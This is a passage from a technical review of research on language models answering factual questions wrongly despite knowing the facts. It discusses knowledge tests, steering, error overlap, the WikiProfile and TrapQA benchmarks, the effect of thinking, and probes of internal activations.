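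*HACK* therefore adds a check that leaves the prompt alone. Steering changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. Simhi and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of right and wrong answers and averaged each group. They then shifted the model's internal state x during new answers:

x′ = x + 5(r − w),

where r is the average for right answers and w the average for wrong ones. They made this shift in 48 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Steering brings in no outside facts, so they reasoned that it can only help when the model already has the answer.

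On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%, respectively. Simhi and colleagues summarise the difference as up to 22% against under 8%. These are percentages of the errors of each kind in the test set, so even in the best case steering left more than three quarters of the errors despite knowledge uncorrected. The few corrections of errors from ignorance could be lucky guesses, or the knowledge test could have wrongly labelled those facts as unknown.

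This supports the distinction better than the added instruction does, though answers the model can only just recall might again be easier to change from right to wrong or back. Steering is not a practical remedy, however. If Llama were asked 10,000 TriviaQA questions whose answers it knows, in the Truthful setting, it would get about 530 wrong, and steering would correct about 90 of those. But steering also made the model lose 4.5% of its right answers, which would add about 430 new errors.

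### Shared knowledge, different errors

Simhi and colleagues also compared what the models knew and where they went wrong. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In the ten-question example from the beginning, one model knew questions 1 to 6 and the other knew 3 to 10. Four questions are in both sets and ten are in at least one, so J = 0.4. J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

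For the known sets of any two of the three models, J was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Simhi and colleagues then looked only at questions that both models knew and compared the errors. Here J ranged from just 0.1 to 0.36. *HACK*, with its milder prompts, gives 0.82 and 0.64 for knowledge and 0.09 to 0.16 for errors. (Its text describes the denominator for errors as all the questions both models know, but the published error rates are too low for that. The values make sense only if the denominator is the questions that at least one model got wrong.)

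The first result suggests that a commonly known set can keep most of the facts each model knows. If two models know equally many facts, the common set keeps a share of 2J/(1 + J) of each model's known facts, which is 90% for a J of 0.82 and 78% for a J of 0.64. A pair of these models would share more than 14,000 known TriviaQA questions. ERBench's largest common set of yes/no questions had only 309 items, although all six models had to know them.

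The second result means two models can know the same facts, fail at similar rates and still fail on mostly different questions. If each model errs on 100 of 1,000 commonly known questions, a J of 0.1 means they share 18 of those errors, and a J of 0.36 means they share 53.

The low figures can still exceed the overlap expected by chance. If the two models erred independently, they would share about 10 errors, for a J of 0.05. At *HACK*'s highest value, 0.16, they would share about 28. Some questions evidently lead more than one model to err, but most errors still occur in only one model.

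Such low overlap limits the precision gained by asking both models the same questions. Suppose their true error rates on commonly known questions are 4.5% and 5.5%, and J for their errors is 0.13. They will disagree on about 7.7% of the questions, and an evaluator will need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95% confidence interval for the gap to exclude zero. If the errors were independent, the evaluator would need only about a quarter more. TriviaQA can supply that many questions for a pair of models, but a common set of a few hundred is too small to distinguish models with such similar error rates.

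An evaluator also can't fairly compare two models on questions chosen because one model got them wrong. If the evaluator collects the known questions that Llama gets wrong and puts them to Mistral, Mistral will look much more reliable, even if the questions come from a commonly known set. The evaluator has to score both models on the whole set or on a random sample of it.

Even a single model gets different questions wrong in different settings. In *HACK*, the overlap J between one model's errors in two settings was 0.29 to 0.47, so a model often answers a question correctly after a Truthful prompt that it gets wrong after a Persona prompt. An evaluator who uses a single prompt may measure the error rate fairly well, but can't tell which facts the model recalls unreliably.

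*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. This need not contradict the results above, because the paper measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, while the Jaccard index compares only which questions the models get wrong. The three models in WACK also come from three different companies, so overlap could well be higher within one company's family of models.

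### Errors the models are certain about

Software could catch many errors despite knowledge by flagging low-probability answers if the model were always uncertain when it made them. *HACK* measures a model's certainty in three ways. One is the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, and another is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. The third, semantic entropy, is based on how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. For each measure, Simhi and colleagues set the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. They count a wrong answer as certain if the model's certainty is above that cut-off.

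Between 9% and 43% of errors despite knowledge were certain by this definition, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These are percentages of a small group of errors. On Natural Questions, for example, about 40% of Mistral's errors despite knowledge were certain by the first measure. Mistral errs on roughly 9% of the questions it knows when the prompt is mild, so certain errors would make up about 4% of the questions it knows.

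High-certainty errors recur across prompts more than other errors do. On Natural Questions, the overlap (J) between a model's high-certainty errors with two different prompts averaged 0.13 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 to 0.14 for equally sized random samples of its errors. This makes the high-certainty errors unlikely to be just noise, but it also raises doubt about the label "known". When a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty after several ordinary prompts, that may be the answer it usually produces, and the prompt used in the knowledge test may be the exception.

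Models trained to follow instructions were worse, assigning higher probabilities to their errors. About 20% of errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of 0.9 or more.

### Several ways to ask for one fact

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used no separate knowledge test. They wrote up to four ways to ask for each type of fact and gave them to Llama-2-7B-chat. They counted a fact as known if at least one wording produced the right answer, and called a failure with any other wording a "known fact hallucination". For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued that this was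 "not clear from the provided biographical information".

That reply is an abstention, not a hallucination, by the definitions used here. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 failures by hand, and only a little over half named a wrong person, place or thing, while 19% expressed uncertainty and 28% were irrelevant. Their count of known fact hallucinations is therefore not comparable with H.

Jiang and colleagues also grouped the failures by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had received in a year. The mix of failures barely differed between groups. Wrong names made up 28 of 51 failures for subjects with under 10,000 views and 28 of 51 for those with over a million. The table can't show whether failures are more common for obscure subjects, because each group contains about 50 failures. To test that, they compared how often the different wordings produced the right answer, and found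 at most a weak link with page views.

This differs from the strong effect of popularity on overall accuracy, but the two findings are compatible. Popularity may mostly affect whether a model can produce a fact at all, and Jiang and colleagues kept only facts that the model produced at least once. This selection also excludes any rare fact that the model has stored but doesn't produce in response to any of the four wordings.

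### Known, or only half known?

The most serious doubt about these experiments is whether the model firmly knew the "known" facts. If a fact passes WACK's first step and fails its second, the model gets it right with one prompt and wrong with another, which is very close to Gekhman and colleagues' definition of MaybeKnown. So what WACK classifies as an error despite knowledge could often be an error on a weakly held fact.

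Some of the evidence fits this reading. Simhi and colleagues varied their knowledge test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the labels agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average. But when they removed the sample questions from the prompt, agreement dropped to about 80%. So changing the prompt can change the label on more questions than the 4% to 6% that the milder settings turned into errors. Error rates were also about twice as high on Natural Questions, where the models knew less and probably held more of their knowledge weakly.

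Weak knowledge explains the recurring, certain errors less well, because a weakly held fact should produce hesitant and varied answers. The three models also share few errors, which counts against the errors simply being on obscure facts, since those should cause trouble for all three. Each model could still have its own set of weakly learned facts.

An evaluator could test this by requiring a right answer to ten varied prompts and then counting errors on an eleventh. The error rate would almost certainly fall, but partly by definition, since requiring right answers to every possible prompt would leave no errors to find. At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues require only one right answer. They used 30 rewordings of each question and found that their labels became fairly stable at about ten. On the typical question whose error they classed as recoverable, a Gemma model answered only 17%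 of the rewordings correctly, and a Llama model 13%. Those facts are far less secure than the ones that pass WACK's test, yet errors on both are described as errors on accessible knowledge. A rate of errors despite knowledge therefore means little unless the knowledge test is reported with it. WikiProfile, a later benchmark, addresses this problem by testing each fact across several phrasings and in both directions.

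Grading adds some uncertainty too. WACK and *HACK* count an answer as right only if the exact expected text appears within the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. They count everything else as a hallucination, including "I don't know", a synonym, or a right answer that comes after a long introduction. An altered prompt could therefore add errors just by making a model wordier. Simhi and colleagues read 40 answers marked as hallucinations and found only one that was correct, but with so small a sample, the true share of correct answers among those marked as hallucinations could be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%. For their study of errors made with certainty, which included instruction-trained models, they allowed ten tokens and removed every doubtful case. This strict filter discarded 10% to 45% of the errors.

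### Larger and newer models

The error rates in WACK and *HACK* come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. *HACK* also tested how certain Gemma-2-27B was of its errors. This model is three times the size of the Gemma model in the main experiments, and it was about as certain of its errors as the smaller one, or slightly more so. The result shows that the errors persist at 27 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how common they would be in a leading commercial model.

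In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. They wrote short biographies that each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that rules one of them out. The model had to choose between the two without searching the web. In one example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", which excludes Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because its training text links him so strongly with relativity.

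On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. These rates cover all questions, whether or not the model knew the facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the relevant facts separately, and many errors remained on questions where the model had answered these separate questions correctly. So newer models can also fail to use facts that they produce when asked directly. But to choose between two scientists, the model must also notice the deciding fact, handle a negation and compare two people, and it could go wrong at any of these steps. These error rates therefore can't replace the missing WACK results on large models, which would require asking for the same fact again in a different way.

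## Tests that separate storing a fact from using it

WACK uses a single knowledge test, while Calderon and colleagues use two. The first checks whether a model has a fact stored, and the second checks whether it can produce that fact however someone asks for it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They put the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking (intermediate text that the model writes before it answers), and collected eight answers to each question.

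### Ten questions about one fact

Every fact in WikiProfile links a subject to an object that appears later in the Wikipedia text. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, the subject is the band Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where the band played its first gig.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the club's name, and the model continues the text. The other keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the club. The passages are typically about 100 words long and don't contain the answer. They resemble the text the model probably learned the fact from, so the model has a good chance of producing the fact if it has stored it.

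Four questions test knowledge. Two are direct, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", and two are reverse, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Each direction has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one closer to how a user would ask. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Another language model marks the answers, and the grade of a question q is

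g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers).

Partly right answers and non-answers don't count. Three right, one wrong, two partly right and two evasive answers therefore give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5, and the two definitions follow from that:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four knowledge questions.

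The definitions differ because one success is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, but reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of the question. The encoding test never allows thinking, because thinking could let a model work out an answer it hadn't stored. Neither measure can replace the hallucination rate H. A model that abstains seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect grade.

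### Five profiles

Suppose a model can complete the passage about Oasis. If it also answers all four questions without thinking, the fact's profile is direct recall. If it names the club but needs thinking to identify the band that first played there, the profile is recall with thinking. If it still fails a question after thinking, the profile is recall failure.

A model that can't complete the passage may still get all four questions right by thinking. It might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding. If thinking doesn't help either, they call it encoding failure.

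| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

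Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts in WikiProfile, respectively, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34%. With thinking, recall failures drop to 11% and 12%. Most of these models' failures on WikiProfile therefore involve facts they have stored.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of all facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, and the small model had stored very little. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41%, so the larger model was also much better at recalling what it had stored.

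### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of two questions is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), although it is equally reliable on both kinds of question. These figures are close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, which narrows the gap, but some of GPT-5's gap surely comes from the counting rule.

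The rule also makes failures look more complete than they are. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so only about 8% of encoded facts failed in both directions, less than a quarter of those counted as recall failures. The rest failed in only one direction; for example, the model could name the club but not the band. An ordinary benchmark that asked only the direct questions would have found about half as many failures.

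A 100-word passage may also help a model guess. The smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't reveal many answers, but a larger model would be better at using hints. Sok and colleagues give much less help in their test of recall, supplying only the first token of the answer. They compare its effect with that of wrong first tokens that fit the same type of answer and are about equally probable. WikiProfile has no such control, but facts from after the models' training could provide one, since the models could not have stored them.

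The multiple-choice questions give some independent evidence that models store facts they can't produce. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to write the answer, but about as hard or easier when they could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But some of the options are easy to eliminate. For example, one question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the options.

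The wording seemed not to affect how often models passed, since none of the 104 comparisons between the two phrasings showed a significant difference. This is consistent with the finding that a new prompt can change which facts a model gets right, because a model can succeed equally often with two wordings but on different facts.

### What happens to rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared the 20% of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages with the 20% from the least viewed. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking raised these figures to about 96% and 83%. For a strong model, then, rarity mostly affects recall, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Small models also had much larger gaps between popular and rare facts in encoding.

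An evaluator could use any of these results to decide which facts Gemini 3 Pro knows. Suppose there are 1,000 popular facts and 1,000 rare ones, and the model fails on a fact if it doesn't pass all four questions without thinking. The published rates then give:

| Knowledge test | Popular facts kept | Rare facts kept | Facts failed without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 995 | 945 | 500 of 1,940 (26%) |
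| Encoded, and known with or without thinking | 954 | 788 | 302 of 1,742 (17%) |
| Encoded, and known without thinking | 842 | 598 | 0 of 1,440 (0%) |

The loosest test keeps nearly all the rare facts, and the model fails on a quarter of the facts that test counts as known. The strictest test removes two fifths of the rare facts and leaves no failures, because it uses the same answers for filtering and scoring. If fresh answers were used for scoring, the model would fail on a few borderline facts. The same 500 failures in the first row would count as errors despite knowledge under the loosest test and as errors from ignorance under the strictest.

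The choice of test matters even more when the set is limited to facts that every compared model knows. Gemma 3 1B encoded 14% of the facts but knew only about 1% without thinking. If it were included in a comparison, the common set could contain nearly 300 facts under the loosest test but only about 20 under the strictest.

### Why thinking helps with a simple question

Thinking can help a model answer even questions that don't need several steps of reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. This fits the idea that thinking helps a model find stored facts. The best models had few unencoded facts to test, though, with only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

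More varied answers could also produce an occasional success, but these models became more consistent when they thought. By contrast, the Gemma models, which were not specially trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer questions reliably.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and asked each question up to 100 times. Thinking raised the chance of at least one right answer, however many attempts they allowed. It nearly doubled that chance in one case with the open model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the questions in one of their two sets needed only one fact, and the more complex questions did not appear to benefit more from thinking.

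Extra computation is part of the explanation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before answering increases the total. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, but on SimpleQA Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

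The content of the thinking matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off and put the recalled facts in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, and the model again answered Birendra. When they used meaningless text of similar length in place of the facts, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, recalled facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

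This way of searching memory can also mislead a model, because it may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. For each one-point increase in accuracy after thinking without false facts, accuracy after thinking with them rose by only 0.84 to 0.86 points. They interpreted this as a sign that false facts still reduce accuracy when the question is the same. But some groups had as few as ten answers, and random variation in small groups also makes this increase smaller. The evidence that false intermediate facts cause wrong answers is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests.

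*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that further training on factual questions can improve their recall. Models may therefore not yet get the full benefit of thinking. The thinking setting is also part of the knowledge test, so if a model may think during that test but not during scoring, some of its "errors despite knowledge" will be due to the change of setting.

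### Two scientists and one deciding fact

WikiProfile tests whether a model can give the same fact when asked in different ways. TrapQA, from Hu and colleagues, tests whether a model can use a fact to answer a different question. Its main part is a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists.

Hu and colleagues found suitable pairs by comparing the profiles of 9,090 scientists with the names removed and keeping the most similar 0.01% of pairs. Gemini wrote the questions and GPT filtered them. One biography describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize.

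In separate conversations, the model also answers two yes-or-no probes, which ask whether Einstein received that prize and whether Witten did. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes both, and the questions where it does so form that model's known set. Because the right answers to the two probes always differ, a model that says "Yes" to everything passes exactly one, but it would have passed ERBench's test every time.

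| Model and thinking level | H, all questions | Both probes right | H when both are right | Errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 57 of 73 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 74 of 92 (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 66 of 182 (36%) |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 159 of 300 (53%) |
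| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 140 of 309 (45%) |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 198 of 344 (58%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 424 of 699 (61%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 600 of 1,089 (55%) |

Depending on the model, between 36% and 80% of errors were on questions for which the model had answered both probes correctly. Gemini has the highest shares because it failed so few probes that almost any error it made had to be on one of these questions. Its error rate on known questions is the lowest in the table, so a high share doesn't mean that a model uses its knowledge badly.

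Filtering changes some comparisons considerably. Over all questions, Claude at high thinking made about twice as many errors as Gemini at high thinking, but each had a 2.6% error rate on its own known set. Almost all of the overall difference comes from questions on which Claude failed a probe. DeepSeek without reasoning barely improves, and its 34.5% error rate is closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two options than to zero. Gemini's lead should also be treated with caution because Gemini wrote the questions.

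Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, as was the case in 61% of questions. GPT-5.2 at high thinking erred on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the rest. A model can probably rule out a scientist more easily when it has stored more facts about them. Consistent with this, every model made more errors when it missed only the probe about the wrong scientist than when it missed only the probe about the right one.

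### Did the models know enough?

Hu and colleagues argue that many errors occur because models fail to use available facts. This conclusion follows only if the models actually knew the two facts and those facts were enough to answer the question.

A single correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because the model may have guessed. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other at random passes both probes as often as it passes just one. GPT-5.2 at high thinking passed exactly one probe on 362 questions and neither on 17. If all its missed probes were random guesses, it would have needed a lucky guess on about 345 of the questions where it passed both. If it also erred on those 345 as often as on the questions where it passed only one probe (37% of the time), they would account for about 127 of its 159 errors despite knowledge.

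By the same calculation, luck explains only about a quarter of Gemini's errors, because Gemini missed so few probes. For Claude at high thinking, the calculation predicts about 103 errors, but Claude made only 66, so it must overstate the number of lucky passes. Models don't guess purely at random. For example, when DeepSeek without reasoning passed only one probe, it had said "Yes" to both 74% of the time, a habit that produces no lucky passes. Luck could still explain a large part of the errors for several models, but measuring how large would require repeated probes.

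Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, ran a stricter test of this kind on smaller models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their questions require a model to combine dates, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. A model had to give the right date consistently across several wordings and also answer a matching sub-question. The consistency requirement removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed on the sub-questions alone, but lowered failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

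Many failures still remained. On the simplest task, with two events more than 50 years apart, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 cases and DeepHermes 3 on 9 of 19, although the two models recalled single dates about equally well. Yu and colleagues read 251 remaining failures from all their tasks and found that 28% were problems of scoring or format. These results support the idea that models can fail to combine facts they firmly know. They don't settle whether GPT-5.2 does so on TrapQA, where the error rate is only 6% and lucky passes and scoring problems could more easily account for all the errors.

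The second condition, that the two facts were enough, is also uncertain because the probes cover only the deciding fact. A model might know that Einstein won the Nobel Prize and Witten didn't, yet wrongly believe that Witten never gave the Gibbs Lecture. The biography would then seem to contradict both candidates, and the model would have to decide which contradiction mattered more. If it chose Einstein, it would have lacked a fact that no probe tested.

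In a control experiment, the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. Claude at low thinking made 5 and DeepSeek without reasoning made 99. The models can therefore compare two people and handle the word "never" when the prompt gives them the facts, and most of the errors must arise when they have to rely on memory. But the profiles supply all the facts at once, so they would help both a model that had failed to use a fact it knew and one that had never known about the Gibbs Lecture.

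Passing the probes isn't necessary for a right answer either. Without reasoning, 38% of DeepSeek's right answers were to questions where it had failed at least one probe. Many of these would be lucky guesses, since each question had only two options. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model answers a multi-step question correctly but can't supply the intermediate facts when prompted step by step. The paper suggests that the model used a shortcut. A filter based on component facts would discard such questions even though the model answers them correctly.

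Hu and colleagues could test their explanation more directly by adding only the two probed facts to the prompt. If the errors disappeared, the model must have failed to recall or use those facts while answering. If the errors persisted, the question required something the probes did not test.

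## Measurements inside the model

Almost every knowledge test so far relies on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. *HACK* shifted activations to correct errors, but researchers can use them to check whether the model has a fact at all.

One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. (The last section used the same word for TrapQA's yes-or-no questions.) A researcher might record the activations for a thousand right answers and a thousand wrong ones, then train the probe to tell them apart.

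A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into more interpretable components. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where b and the components d are fixed, and the strengths a change with the text. There are many thousands of components, but all except a few have zero strength at any given word. Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each component responds to.

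### Components for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for model components that separate entities a model knows from those it doesn't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

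They then scored each component by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activate it from the share of known entities that do. For components that respond to unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked the components by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the highest, which rules out a component that works only for films. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the "known" component responds to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" component responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

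The two components separate known from unknown items far from perfectly. On 283 songs released after the models' training data end, the unknown component was active for 53% in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the 9-billion-parameter one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known component was active for 6%, 22% and 13% in the same models. Some new titles may match older ones, but an evaluator who relied on the unknown component alone would fail to flag nearly half of these songs as unknown in the Gemma models.

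To test whether the components affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model read 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown component made the model refuse almost every question, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when they added the known component.

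On average, though, adding the known component reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama it didn't reduce them at all. The additions were also about twice the size of the activations themselves. The evidence that the unknown component promotes refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the known component causes invention.

A result from Ferrando and colleagues bears directly on ERBench. They asked a model, "Are you sure you know the player…?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Its activations distinguished known from unknown names, but its yes-or-no answers mostly did not reflect the difference.

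### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the model's components influence one another. A group of "can't answer" components appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Components that respond to familiar entities suppress this group, which allows the model to answer.

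When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When they strengthened the "known answer" components during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the components that had responded to Michael Jordan were active too, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, Claude had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

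These interventions also had to be much stronger than the natural activations, and strengthening the "unknown name" components wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Karpathy case shows that an error can arise this way, but not how many errors do.

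### Knowing an entity and knowing a fact about it

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit that description, because Lindsey and colleagues attribute the wrong guess to something Claude did know about him, that he works on deep learning. They don't report asking for his papers in other ways, so the error could have come from ignorance or occurred despite knowledge.

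An evaluation can make the same mistake if it tests whether a model knows an entity and then asks for any fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues count a model as knowing a film if it gives the director and genre correctly, even if it gets the screenwriter, release date, length and cast wrong. That rule is reasonable for finding components that respond to familiar names. But an evaluator who then asks this model for the film's length would be wrong to label its incorrect answer an error despite knowledge. As with the mislabelled facts discussed earlier, even a small share of such questions can account for half the reported errors.

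Familiarity with a subject also makes errors harder to detect from a model's activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on strong but misleading associations with the subject, as in the Karpathy example, from those that don't. Activations for the first kind overlap with those for right answers, because the model is recalling something about the subject in both cases. For a Llama model, a detector could tell these errors from right answers only 48% to 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The paper concludes that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

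### Right answers that a model never writes

Entity components can't show whether a model has one particular fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by scoring many possible answers to each question. They define the degree of knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities a model gives to words, while internal scores can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

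Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B and had another model grade them. If the expected answer wasn't among the samples, they added it. They computed the internal score with a probe that used the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer.

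One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two right answers and four wrong ones on Gemma's list, there were eight pairs to compare:

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
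| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the probe is right, a test based on output would therefore understate Gemma's knowledge more than Llama's. In every case the best external score was the probability of "True", so asking a model to check an answer reveals some of what it knows but fails to write.

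The model gave no right answer in 1,000 samples for 56% of the questions. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the expected answer above every wrong one although the model had never written it. Even a lenient knowledge test that requires only one right answer would attribute the model's errors on this 9% to ignorance.

However, K measures only how answers are ranked, so an answer can rank first with a low score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right. The practical benefit was small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the expected one.

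### What a probe may have learned

A probe may learn the answers from its training data instead of reading them from the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using separate questions for training and testing. For questions about marriages, they also checked that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that the model's activations would probably contain the relevant fact.

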